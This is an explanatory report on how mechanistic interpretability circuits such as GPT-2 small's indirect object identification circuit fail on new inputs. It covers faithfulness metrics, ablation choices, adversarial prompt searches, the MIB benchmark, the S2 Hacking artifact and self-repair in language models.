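# How mechanistic interpretability explanations are revised after failing on new inputs

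## What is a mechanistic explanation, and what does it mean for one to fail on new inputs?

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by describing the internal parts and steps that produce it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with behavioural study, which collects inputs and outputs and treats the model as a black box. Researchers have to work out the internal steps because nobody writes them in advance. Training produces them by adjusting millions of numbers until the network does well at its task.

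Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that someone who understands a network's mechanisms should be able to use that knowledge to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach some other practical goal. In practice, researchers usually apply a narrower standard. They pick one task, write a set of prompts (input texts) that exercise it, and count an explanation as good if it accounts for the model's performance on that set. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers typically analyse an explanation only in the prompt format they started from. An explanation can therefore account for the prompts it was developed on but fail on other inputs.

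### The indirect object circuit

The most studied explanation of this kind describes how GPT-2 small, a language model with 117 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019, completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives something, so the task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out the explanation in *Interpretability in the Wild*.

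A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to it coming next. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, which process the text one after another. Each position in the text has a long list of numbers, which each layer reads and adds to using two kinds of components, attention heads and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs). An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to a later one. It computes a weight for each earlier position and copies a transformed version of the information there; researchers say that it "attends" to positions with a high weight. An MLP works on each position separately. Because the components' contributions are added together, an experimenter can remove or replace one and measure how the logits change.

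A circuit is a subset of these components, with the connections between them, that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour. The IOI circuit contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, and Wang and colleagues claim that it implements three steps:

1. Find the names in the sentence so far (John, Mary, John).
2. Drop any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

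Duplicate token heads detect the repeated name. They act at the second "John", attend to the first "John", and write out its position. Induction heads get the same information indirectly. Previous token heads copy information about the first "John" onto the word right after it, and the induction heads, acting at the second "John", pick it up there. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) act at the end of the prompt. They pass the signal from the second "John" to the name mover heads, steering them away from both Johns. The name mover heads copy whichever name they attend to into the output, and with John suppressed, they mostly copy Mary.

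Two more types of head fit the three steps less neatly. Negative name mover heads make the name they attend to a less likely output, which lowers the model's confidence. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedges against high loss when the model is wrong. Backup name mover heads do not normally carry the answer to the output, but they start to when an experimenter disables the regular name movers.

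### Removing parts and swapping them

Most of the evidence for a circuit comes from ablation, which means replacing a component's output with something uninformative to remove its contribution. The crudest replacement is zero, but zero is arbitrary, and later components may rely on the average value they usually receive. Wang and colleagues found the results of zero ablation noisy for this reason, so they instead used the component's average output over prompts with the same sentence structure but three unrelated names. A third option, resample ablation, uses the component's output from one other input.

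The choice of ablation affects what gets removed. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) explains that averaging and resampling delete the information that varies across the prompts and keep whatever stays constant. In the IOI case, the information that some name comes next survives the ablation, so the circuit only has to determine which name.

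Ablation shows that a component matters. To find out what its output encodes, researchers use an interchange intervention, in which they copy an internal value from the model's run on one input into its run on another. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) builds a general theory of interpretability around this operation.

The claim is that the duplicate token heads encode where the first "John" stands, not that the name is John. One way to test this is to run the model on "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the first "John" is the second of the two names, and copy the output of these heads into a run on the original sentence, where the second name is Mary. If the claim is right, the later heads will attend less to Mary's position, and the model's preference for "Mary" should drop. Wang and colleagues ran swaps of this sort on the duplicate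 token and induction heads together. Changing the position signal produced at least 88% of the drop that they got from patching the S-inhibition heads. Changing the name but not the position produced less than 8% of it.

When researchers have a complete algorithm in mind, they can run many such swaps on the network and make the matching change in the algorithm each time. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) measures the match by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

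### Scoring a circuit

For IOI the usual measure of performance is the logit difference: the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, averaged over many prompts. Zero means no preference. Over 100,000 prompts GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56, and it ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. (A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.)

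Faithfulness is how closely a circuit, with everything outside it ablated, reproduces the full model's behaviour. Researchers calculate it in more than one way. The simple version is a ratio:

faithfulness = circuit score ÷ full model score

Wang and colleagues measured a gap of 0.46 between the IOI circuit's score (3.10) and the full model's (3.56). The circuit therefore reached 87% of the model's score, and the other 13% was unexplained even on the original prompts.

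The ratio takes no account of what the model would score with *every* component ablated. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, therefore subtract that baseline from both numbers:

faithfulness = (circuit score − fully ablated score) ÷ (full model score − fully ablated score)

In this version, a score of 0 means the circuit recovers nothing beyond the baseline, and 1 means it matches the model. The example below applies both formulas to invented numbers for a circuit found on ordinary prompts and then tested on altered ones.

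| Prompts | Full model | Circuit | Fully ablated | Simple ratio | Baseline subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Altered | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.50 | 2.00 |

The formulas agree when the baseline is zero. A positive baseline below the full model's score moves the result further from 1, whether it was above or below 1, and a negative baseline moves it closer. A faithfulness figure is therefore hard to compare with others unless its formula is given. Some work doesn't use ratios. For example, *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) defines faithfulness through the difference between the two scores, so lower is better.

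On the altered prompts, the ratio of 1.5 means that the circuit prefers the right answer more strongly than the full model does. This counts against the explanation because its aim was to describe the model, whose preference for the right answer is much weaker on these prompts while the circuit's is unchanged. Something outside the circuit must be lowering the full model's preference, and the explanation omits this component, which the ablation removed. Anyone who used the circuit to predict how often the model picks the wrong name would predict too few mistakes. Nainani and colleagues measured ratios well above 1 on altered IOI prompts and read them as a sign that the circuit was unfaithful.

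The negative name mover heads, for example, lower the logit difference. A researcher who wanted the highest possible score would be tempted to leave them out, even though they are part of how the model behaves. Mueller and colleagues deal with the ambiguity by using two measures. One rewards circuits that help performance, so higher is better. The other adds up the score's distance from 1 in either direction, so 0 is best. The second measure is the relevant one for judging whether an explanation has failed.

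### What exactly has failed?

The IOI explanation contains at least three claims that need different evidence: which components matter, what role each one has, and which algorithm they carry out together.

The list of components already showed signs of being incomplete on the original prompts. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the regular name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, which is how they discovered the backups. They then tested for further gaps by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, which should reduce the performance of both about equally if the circuit contains everything the model uses. The effects were about equal when they removed heads at random or one type at a time, but a deliberate search for the worst combination found a discrepancy of 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit also leaves all the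 MLPs in place without explaining them, although the model cannot do the task when the MLPs after the first layer are removed.

Overlap in components does not show that a circuit is faithful to the model. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) describes an automatically found circuit that contained at least 90% of the hand-found components for indirect object identification (IOI) but had a faithfulness of 0%. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, argue that more than one circuit can preserve the same behaviour.

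An explanation can correctly include a component but be wrong about its role. For example, earlier research had found that induction heads help the model predict B when a text contains A followed by B, and later A again. In the IOI circuit, the same heads supply a pointer to the first "John". The earlier description was accurate for the inputs it was based on, but it would have misled anyone who applied it to the IOI circuit without checking.

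The algorithm is the most ambitious claim, and outputs alone cannot establish it. Suppose every test prompt had the form "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The rule "output the first name" would always be correct. The IOI prompts come in both name orders, which eliminates that rule, but "output the name that isn't the subject of the last clause" still gives the same answers as the three steps on all of them. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, which requires matching outputs, from what it calls explanatory faithfulness, which requires the intermediate steps to match the model's own.

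On new inputs, any one of these claims can be false while the others still hold. The model might still need all 26 heads on a new kind of sentence, but one head might attend to an unexpected position, so the claim about its role would be wrong. Each head might keep its usual role while their combined effect no longer matches the three steps, so the claim about the algorithm would be wrong. Or the model might still drop the repeated name but use other heads to do it, so the algorithm would be right but the list of components would be wrong. Researchers can't tell from a faithfulness score alone which of these has happened.

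### Which new inputs?

Inputs can be new in several ways. Held-out inputs come from the same source as the inputs researchers used to build the explanation, but were set aside while they built it. They might use the same sentence templates with different names, for example. Mueller and colleagues' hidden test set contains names and objects that never appear in their public data. Failure on held-out inputs suggests that the explanation depends on incidental features of the original sample.

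A prompt variant keeps the task but changes the wording, length or structure. For example, it might add a sentence about the weather before John hands over the drink. The right answer is still "Mary", and none of the three steps involves weather, so on a plain reading the explanation should still hold. But if the explanation was reported only as a circuit for 15 sentence templates, it is less clear that it was meant to cover this variant.

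Researchers choose other inputs to try to break the explanation. They look for a sentence on which the proposed algorithm gives a wrong answer or none, then check what the model does. Wang and colleagues did this with prompts in which both names occur twice. Such prompts are the strongest test of the claim about the algorithm, because they can distinguish between rules that agree on all other inputs.

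In all of these situations, the explanation is compared with the model's behavior rather than the correct answer. If GPT-2 small gets a prompt wrong, a faithful circuit should get it wrong too. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small's accuracy on IOI is 79.7%, so there are many errors to explain. (The 99.3% above counts only which of the two names ranks higher.) Some inputs can't test a task explanation because the model can't do the task. GPT-2 small got 6% on the multiple-choice questions in the benchmark of Mueller and colleagues, who say that a model should generally perform a task well before a mechanistic analysis of it means much.

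### What researchers can do about a failure

Suppose the IOI circuit scores 0.87 on its original prompts and 0.60 on prompts with a long clause in the middle. Researchers could respond in four broad ways.

One response to a failure is to blame the test. Perhaps the averages used for the ablation came from short sentences and don't suit long ones, so the ablation itself damaged the circuit and lowered the score. Researchers then keep the explanation and change the measurement.

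Another option is to rewrite the explanation by adding a head or a connection, giving an existing head a different role, or replacing one of the three steps. Sharkey and colleagues write more generally that when a test refutes a hypothesis about a network, researchers must improve either the way they divided the network into parts or their account of what the parts do.

The researcher can also narrow the explanation to cover only short sentences, or split it in two, with one circuit for short sentences and another for long ones.

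Finally, the researcher can treat the failures as noise. Scores vary from one sample of prompts to the next. The variation expected from sampling alone is the noise floor, and a difference smaller than that does not count as a failure. A drop from 0.87 to 0.85 on fifty prompts might well fall below it. A drop to 0.60 would be harder to attribute to noise, unless a handful of odd prompts accounted for most of the drop.

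## How do researchers find the inputs on which an explanation fails?

A faithfulness score is usually an average over many prompts, and an average doesn't show how the errors are distributed. Suppose a researcher tests two circuits on 200 prompts and scores each prompt from 0 (the circuit reproduces none of the model's behaviour) to 1 (it reproduces the behaviour perfectly). One circuit gets 180 prompts exactly right and 20 completely wrong. The other reproduces every prompt at 90%. Their means are the same:

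(180 × 1 + 20 × 0) ÷ 200 = 0.90

(200 × 0.9) ÷ 200 = 0.90

A circuit that is slightly inaccurate on every prompt may lack several minor components, while one that fails completely on 20 prompts probably lacks something the model uses only on those 20. Researchers have to read the 20 prompts individually to notice what they share, such as a mention of a hospital, which is a clue about what is missing.

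An average can hide errors that occur on every prompt. Suppose the model's logit difference is always 4, while the circuit's is 7 on half the prompts and 1 on the other half. The circuit's mean is also 4, so the simple faithfulness ratio is 1, even though the circuit is off by 3 on every prompt.

Rare failures may not turn up in the sample. If a circuit fails on a share *f* of prompts, the chance that *n* random prompts include no failure is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With 200 prompts, a researcher has a 13% chance of missing a failure that affects one prompt in 100, and an 82% chance of missing one that affects one in 1,000. The researcher would need about 3,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing the rarer failure at least once.

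### The worst prompts in a large sample

Researchers can take a large sample of prompts, score each one separately and read those with the worst scores. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) did this for three published circuits. The IOI and greater-than circuits come from GPT-2 small, and the docstring circuit comes from a small four-layer model. The greater-than circuit completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1673 to the year 16" with a two-digit number above 73. The docstring circuit predicts which parameter of a Python function the function's documentation will describe next.

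Their measure was the KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions over the next token:

KL divergence = Σ P(t) × ln(P(t) ÷ Q(t))

P(t) is the probability that the full model gives to token t, Q(t) is the probability that the circuit gives to it, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is 0 when the distributions are identical and large when the circuit gives very little probability to a token that the model considers likely. If the model is almost certain of the next token, a divergence of 0.6 means that the circuit gives that token a probability of about 55%. A divergence of 2.5 means about 8%, and 7 means about 0.1%. Unlike the logit difference between two names, this measure also detects when the circuit prefers a third word, such as "them".

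They used resample ablation and tried two rules for choosing the second input, which supplies the replacement values. The matched rule is the one researchers had used to find the circuits. For IOI, it changes the names but keeps the place and object. Under the mixed rule, the second input could be any input from the task, so the place and object usually changed too. They ran a million pairs of inputs per circuit under each rule.

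| Circuit | Rule | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 3.85 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | Matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 6.06 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | Matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| IOI | Mixed | 5.15 | 9.25 | 10.81 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | Mixed | 3.91 | 8.03 | 9.46 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | Mixed | 2.09 | 4.23 | 4.63 | 5.31 |

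uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso set no cut-off for what counts as a failure, so the share of failures depends on where the reader draws the line. Under the matched rule, 1% of IOI pairs had a divergence of 2.49 or more, and 0.1% had 3.85 or more. The worst pair was more than 15 standard deviations above the mean. (In a normal distribution, even the 99.99th percentile is less than 4 standard deviations above it.) A researcher who saw only the mean of 0.59 would not expect errors of this size.

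The sentences on which the circuit did worst looked ordinary. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house, and then "Jacob gave a necklace to". The full model's top answer was "Stephen", which is correct, but the circuit's was "Jacob" by a wide margin. On all ten of the worst matched pairs that the paper lists, the model's top answer was the correct name and the circuit's was the repeated name, which the IOI algorithm is supposed to drop.

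The mixed values are harder to interpret. One of the ten worst IOI pairs has a divergence of 13.35 even though the circuit still ranks the right name first. A divergence that large should mean that the circuit gives the right name almost no probability, so the mixed values are safer for ranking inputs than for judging the size of the errors. The mixed rule can also be disputed as a test because it removes information that researchers left in place when they found the circuit. They defend the rule on the grounds that none of the heads in the IOI explanation is supposed to depend on the place or the object.

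### From worst cases to a pattern

A list of bad inputs is most useful when the inputs have something in common. In the IOI data, many of the worst inputs involved romantic objects. Although the sentences used eight different objects, "kiss" or "necklace" appeared in six of the ten worst mixed pairs and seven of the ten worst matched pairs. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit are dormant in most contexts and become active in romantic ones.

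Ten examples can fit more than one explanation, though. In all ten of the worst mixed pairs, the right answer is a woman's name and the second input contains only names usually given to men. On that list alone, gender explains the failures at least as well as romance does. Gender does much worse on the matched list, where seven of the ten right answers are men's names. The researchers also grouped all the inputs by object, not just the top ten. "Kiss" and "necklace" still did especially badly at the high percentiles, but so did some other objects and some combinations of object and place, and the researchers had no mechanistic account of why.

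The docstring circuit seemed to have a clear pattern too. In seven of its ten worst mixed pairs, the second input was the same function, which had a parameter called "file". The circuit predicted "file" each time, although the function it was meant to complete had no such parameter. But here a wider check did not produce a hypothesis that the researchers could confirm statistically.

The greater-than circuit did much better. Even on its ten worst mixed pairs, its most likely number always matched the model's. These pairs combined a late year, such as 1694, with a second input whose year ended in 01. Very few two-digit numbers are above 94 and nearly all are above 01, so the two inputs require very different distributions, and we should expect some divergence.

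Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso prove a formula for how large a sample this method needs. If a sample has at least 1,049 independent inputs, its 99.5th percentile is an upper limit for the true 99th percentile, with 95% confidence. For the 99.9th percentile, with a tighter margin and 99.9% confidence, the required number rises to 31,236. Their main experiment combined 1,000 first inputs with 1,000 second inputs to make a million pairs. These pairs were not independent, so the most extreme percentiles are less certain than they would be with a million independent pairs.

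### Pass-or-fail tests for a whole circuit

Researchers need more than the worst cases to judge the circuit as a whole. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi and colleagues propose three criteria for an ideal circuit and a statistical test for each. The circuit should do the task as well as the full model does, the model should lose the ability when the circuit is removed, and the circuit should have no unnecessary connections.

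The test for the first criterion counts the inputs on which the circuit scores higher than the full model. If the two are equivalent, the circuit should score higher about half the time. The test allows a true share of 40% to 60%, and a circuit fails if its result would have less than a 5% chance of occurring with a true share in that range.

For the second, they remove the circuit and check whether the remaining model's scores are still statistically related to the full model's scores on the same inputs. They measure the dependence between the two sets of scores, then shuffle one set many times and measure it again after each shuffle. If the real value is higher than nearly all the shuffled ones, the rest of the model still holds information about the task, so the circuit fails.

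For the third test, researchers estimate how much removing a useless connection changes the score. They add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the added connections and record the change, repeating this up to 10,000 times. If removing one of the circuit's own connections changes the score no more than removing an added one did, that connection is superfluous.

They tested six circuits. Two were synthetic circuits from networks that a compiler had built from a known program, so the correct circuit was known in advance. The others were IOI, greater-than, docstring and an induction circuit from a two-layer model. The percentages below are the share of inputs on which each circuit outscored the model.

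| Circuit | As good as the model? | Nothing left without it? | No superfluous connections? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail (3%) | Pass | Pass |
| IOI | Fail (24%) | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail (7%) | Fail | Fail |
| Docstring | Fail (10%) | Fail | Unclear |

The docstring entry is unclear because Shi and colleagues count the circuit as a pass in the main text but report in an appendix that fewer than half of its connections were distinguishable from useless ones. They could also remove about half of the greater-than circuit's connections, and about 20% of the IOI circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness. They defined faithfulness here as the average squared difference between the circuit's score and the model's.

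The passes are weaker evidence than the failures. A circuit passes unless the data provide clear evidence against it, and a small dataset may not provide that even when the circuit is flawed. The induction data were only 40 text sequences, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests fail to detect a real difference. The first test also counts how often the circuit outscores the model but not by how much, so the invented circuit that scored 7 on half of its prompts and 1 on the rest, against a steady 4 for the model, would pass.

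Despite these failures, the IOI and greater-than circuits capture a lot of what the model does on their tasks. In a more lenient test, both were significantly more faithful than random sets of connections that included 90% of the model. But they are not equivalent to the model, even on the kind of input used to find them.

### Inputs that differ by design

Drawing more samples won't reveal failures that lie outside the sampled distribution. To find those, researchers have to construct inputs that differ from the original ones in some known way. They can test whether an explanation found on one prompt variant holds on another, or choose inputs that require the model to generalise a rule, as Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) did in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*.

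Many explanations involve simplification. An attention head contains too many numbers to plot or describe, so researchers often reduce them to a few dimensions and interpret those. If the reduced version contains what matters, a model that runs on it should behave like the original. Friedman and colleagues tested this by building such simplified models and comparing them with the originals on familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

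The researchers first trained a two-layer model on sequences of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent opening bracket that is still unmatched. One test set kept familiar arrangements of opening and closing brackets but changed the bracket types. Others had new arrangements, or deeper nesting than the model had seen in training. The original model's accuracy was perfect on the familiar arrangements, nearly perfect on the new ones, and about 75% on the deeper nesting.

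One simplification kept only the directions in which the second layer's attention head varied most over 1,000 training sequences. With 4 of the 32 dimensions kept, the simplified model's predictions matched the original's nearly 100% of the time on familiar arrangements. On new arrangements, their predictions differed considerably because the simplified model made mistakes that the original did not. Relying on the simplified model would therefore have led researchers to underestimate how well the original generalises.

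Another simplification produced the opposite error. It forced the same head to put all its attention on the position with the highest weight. This version matched the original on everything except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. The original sometimes gave its highest weight to the right bracket but still made a mistake because it also attended to others. Because the simplification removed that source of error, a researcher relying on it would have overestimated the model.

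Friedman and colleagues attribute the first result to the way reducing the dimensions keeps whatever varies most in the sample, which isn't necessarily what matters on harder inputs. In this model, it preserved coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but lost finer distinctions between depths. The coarse information was enough for the familiar sequences.

The researchers repeated the dimension reduction on a four-layer model trained on Java functions to predict the next character of code. The new inputs included functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go. They simplified one attention head at a time and counted how often the prediction stayed the same, using only characters that the original model got right. Agreement was consistently lower on the unfamiliar languages. The gap was largest for a head that seemed to copy words from earlier in the function. When they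 reduced it to 16 of its 64 dimensions, agreement on repeated words fell to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages.

Agreement depended heavily on the kind of new input. It was no worse on Java functions with deeper nesting than on ordinary Java functions, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues about which bracket comes next. The gaps were also small for spaces and standard keywords, but larger for closing brackets and repeated words, where the model needs one specific piece of earlier text. A researcher looking for failures should therefore include inputs that depend on such specific pieces of text. The experiments used small models and simplified only one component at a time, so they don't establish how common the problem is in explanations of larger models.

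### What the MIB benchmark holds back

These three studies date from 2023 and 2024, and none of the circuits or simplifications came from a model larger than GPT-2 small. Held-out testing has since become part of a shared benchmark, MIB (Mueller and colleagues, 2025), which includes models with up to 8 billion parameters and divides the data for each task into four parts. Researchers find their circuits on a training set, adjust their methods on a validation set and check progress on a public test set. The fourth part is private, and researchers have to submit their circuits to an online leaderboard to get a score on it.

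The new names and objects in the private IOI prompts protect against a circuit that depends on particular ones, but they provide little evidence about other kinds of new input. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a competition based on MIB, describes the private sets but mentions no other deliberate change, such as longer sentences, different wording or a different sentence structure. It also doesn't describe any search for inputs that break a circuit. In the terms of this report, MIB tests held-out inputs but not prompt variants.

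MIB's scores are also averages. In the competition, the best methods came within 0.02 of the full model on the private IOI prompts for GPT-2 small, compared with 0.75 for randomly chosen components. These figures are distances from a faithfulness of 1, with the baseline subtracted, averaged over circuits of different sizes. The circuits therefore carry over to new names on average, but a problem like the kiss-and-necklace one could easily go unnoticed. The private set has 1,000 IOI prompts, so there is a 37% chance that it contains no example of a failure that affects one prompt in 1,000. The multiple-choice task has only 50 private questions, so the chance of missing a failure that affects one question in 50 is about the same.

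One of the competition's more successful methods might even make such failures harder to find. Its developers noticed that a connection could appear to help on one sample of prompts and hurt on another, so they recalculated the scores on many resamples of the training data and removed the connections whose scores had an unstable sign. Arad and colleagues think this brought the circuits closer to the full model by suppressing components with strong but inconsistent effects. But a component that matters only in romantic sentences would also have an inconsistent effect, so a method like this could remove it from the circuit while the average score improved.

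## Is the fault in the explanation or in the test?

The IOI algorithm drops every repeated name, so it has nothing left to output when a prompt repeats both names. Wang and colleagues had tried such prompts on the full GPT-2 small, but not on their circuit. Nainani and colleagues tested both the model and the circuit, using the usual John-and-Mary prompts with added mentions of Mary, the right answer. Their DoubleIO variant inserts "Mary was happy" before John hands over the drink, and TripleIO also inserts "Mary sat on a bench".

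The three steps give no answer on either DoubleIO or TripleIO. On TripleIO, if the model suppressed the most frequent name, it would wrongly answer "John". Nainani and colleagues generated 200 prompts of each kind and calculated faithfulness as the circuit's logit difference divided by the full model's.

| Measure | Original prompts | DoubleIO | TripleIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model's logit difference | 3.484 | 2.118 | 1.227 |
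| Circuit's logit difference | 3.119 | 2.722 | 3.174 |
| Faithfulness | 0.895 | 1.285 | 2.586 |

The model does worse on the variants but still tends to get them right. A logit difference of 2.118 makes "Mary" about eight times as probable as "John", and 1.227 makes it about three times as probable. The circuit does almost as well on DoubleIO as on the original prompts, and slightly better on TripleIO. But the algorithm can't produce these answers, and the circuit no longer matches the model. A researcher who checked only whether the circuit picks the right name would miss both problems and conclude that the explanation generalises very well.

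### S2 Hacking

The circuit succeeded because of how the test treated the second "Mary". The IOI circuit specifies which heads matter and where in the sentence each one matters. John is the only repeated name in the original prompts, so the circuit includes the duplicate token heads only at the second "John", which Wang and colleagues label S2. To score the circuit, researchers replace everything outside it with averages, including those same heads' outputs at the second "Mary".

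Nainani and colleagues traced the consequences on DoubleIO prompts. (Head 3.0 is head 0 in layer 3, counting both from zero.)

1. In the full model, duplicate token head 3.0 responds about equally to the two repeated names. In the circuit, the ablation has removed the signal from the second "Mary", so the head favours John.
2. Induction heads 5.5 and 5.9 show the same shift towards John.
3. S-inhibition head 8.6 gets its information from these earlier heads. In the full model it splits its attention about evenly between the second "John" and the second "Mary". In the circuit it gives "John" more than twice as much.
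4. The name mover heads therefore receive a strong signal to avoid John and very little to avoid Mary, so they output "Mary".

The ablation removed one of the two repetitions that make the prompt hard, always the one that pushes the model towards the wrong answer. Nainani and colleagues call this S2 Hacking. It can't occur on the original prompts, which repeat only one name.

Most of the circuit's other heads attend to much the same positions as they do on the original prompts. S-inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend mostly to the second "John" even in the full model, which helps explain why the model still tends to get DoubleIO right.

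### Repairing the wiring

If this diagnosis is right, restoring the signal from the second "Mary" should make the circuit worse at the task but more like the model. Nainani and colleagues restored 10 connections, two for each of five heads (three duplicate token heads and two previous token heads). The circuit's logit difference on DoubleIO fell from 2.722 to 1.621. Restoring paths from the first "Mary" had little effect, and no other word brought the circuit as close to the model. For TripleIO, they added the same 10 connections and another 10 for the third "Mary", and the logit difference fell to 0.974.

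By the same ratio as before, the repaired circuits have a faithfulness of 0.765 on DoubleIO and 0.778 on TripleIO. (The logit differences give a slightly different figure for TripleIO, 0.79.) The TripleIO score is now much closer to 1 than the earlier 2.586. The DoubleIO score improved only slightly, from 0.285 too high to 0.235 too low.

Nainani and colleagues also repeated the original search for important heads on the new prompts and found the same ones. They conclude that the model reuses all 26 heads, and that the original circuit supplies 92% of the connections in the DoubleIO circuit and 85% in the TripleIO circuit. The first conclusion depends on what counts as a component. Wang and colleagues counted a head at a particular position as a component, and by that definition the repaired circuits contain new components, because the duplicate token heads now also act at the second "Mary".

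The revised circuit has different connections, but it doesn't fully explain how the model chooses which name to suppress, since both names now send a signal that they are repeated. Nainani and colleagues found a clue in head 2.2, a previous token head that attends mainly to whichever name came first. Both the model and the revised circuit also do better when Mary comes first.

Name order can't be the whole answer, because the right name comes first in some prompts and second in others. The direction of the effect is also puzzling. If the circuit's account is right, copying more information about the first name should suppress that name more, so the model should do worse when Mary comes first. Nainani and colleagues leave a closer study of this choice to future work.

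The explanation was incomplete, and the test hid this by inflating the circuit's score. Nainani and colleagues are right that S2 Hacking isn't how the model solves the task, but the ablation removed only what the circuit had left out. A circuit that was complete for these prompts would have included the paths from the second "Mary", so the same test would have left them intact.

### The same circuit under different ablations

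The choice of ablation can change the test result even on the original prompts. Wang and colleagues got their figure of 87% by replacing the output of whole heads with averages, except at the positions the circuit specifies. Miller and colleagues used the same measure, the circuit's logit difference as a percentage of the model's, but varied the ablation. Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads gave much higher scores. Using values from one other prompt instead of averages gave lower scores, and so did ignoring the positions. Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. A negative score means the circuit prefers the wrong name.

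The IOI circuit is a claim about particular connections at particular positions, so Miller and colleagues say researchers should test it with the version that cuts connections at those positions. That version had a median well over 100%, so the test that best matches the claim gives a less reassuring result than the published one.

The choice of replacement values can greatly affect a circuit's score, as it did for a circuit in the language model Pythia-2.8B that recalls which sport an athlete plays. The score is the share of correct answers when choosing among football, baseball and basketball. When Miller and colleagues replaced everything in the model with averages, it scored about 33%, the same as random guessing. When they instead used values from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, it scored 0%, because those values carried evidence for a wrong answer. The circuit also scored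 0% when the rest of the model was replaced with these values, but it had to overcome a misleading signal from the parts that were supposed to be switched off. Miller and colleagues don't count the circuit's 0% as a refutation, since the original researchers wanted to locate where the recall happens and had not claimed to find a full circuit.

A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on whether you average before or after dividing. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives a faithfulness of 1, while dividing prompt by prompt and then averaging the ratios gives 1.375. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the ratios made the IOI circuit's score substantially higher.

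Miller and colleagues also studied such disagreements in small compiled networks, where the underlying program is known. One network computes, at each position in a string, the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only information about position. The circuit needs this connection under zero ablation, which destroys the information, but not under resample ablation, which preserves it because positions are the same in every input.

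An earlier evaluation tested three automatic circuit-finding methods that rely on resampling, but it graded them against the list of connections needed under zero ablation. All three seemed to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues switched to the list that is correct for resampling and made all three methods work on individual connections. Each method then recovered the circuit perfectly, so the fault was clearly in the test.

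They conclude that a set of prompts alone doesn't define a correct circuit. Researchers who want to explain how GPT-2 small predicts that a name comes next should use zero ablation, and those who only want to explain how it predicts which name should use mean ablation.

### Backup components

Ablation can also mislead because the rest of the model changes in response. The backup name mover heads in the IOI circuit are one example. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave the model factual prompts, such as one asking which sport a player plays, and measured each layer's importance both by its direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer and by how much that logit fell when they ablated the layer.

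The fall should be at least as large as the direct contribution, because ablating a layer also removes its output from what later layers receive. For most layers and prompts, the fall was smaller. In individual cases, McGrath and colleagues found that ablating one attention layer made a later one contribute more. Dropout, a training technique that disables parts of a network at random and so encourages spare capacity, cannot be the cause, because the model was trained without it.

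Compensation also occurs on ordinary text. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured it in Pythia-1B on a million tokens from the model's training data. For many heads in the later layers, other components partly compensated when a head was ablated, but the output still showed a small but noticeable change.

Some of the compensation after ablation comes from heads that were already active, rather than from backup heads taking over. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examined GPT-2 small after ablation of the three main name mover heads. It attributes 39% of the compensation to two negative heads, which normally push the right name down and do so less once the name movers are gone.

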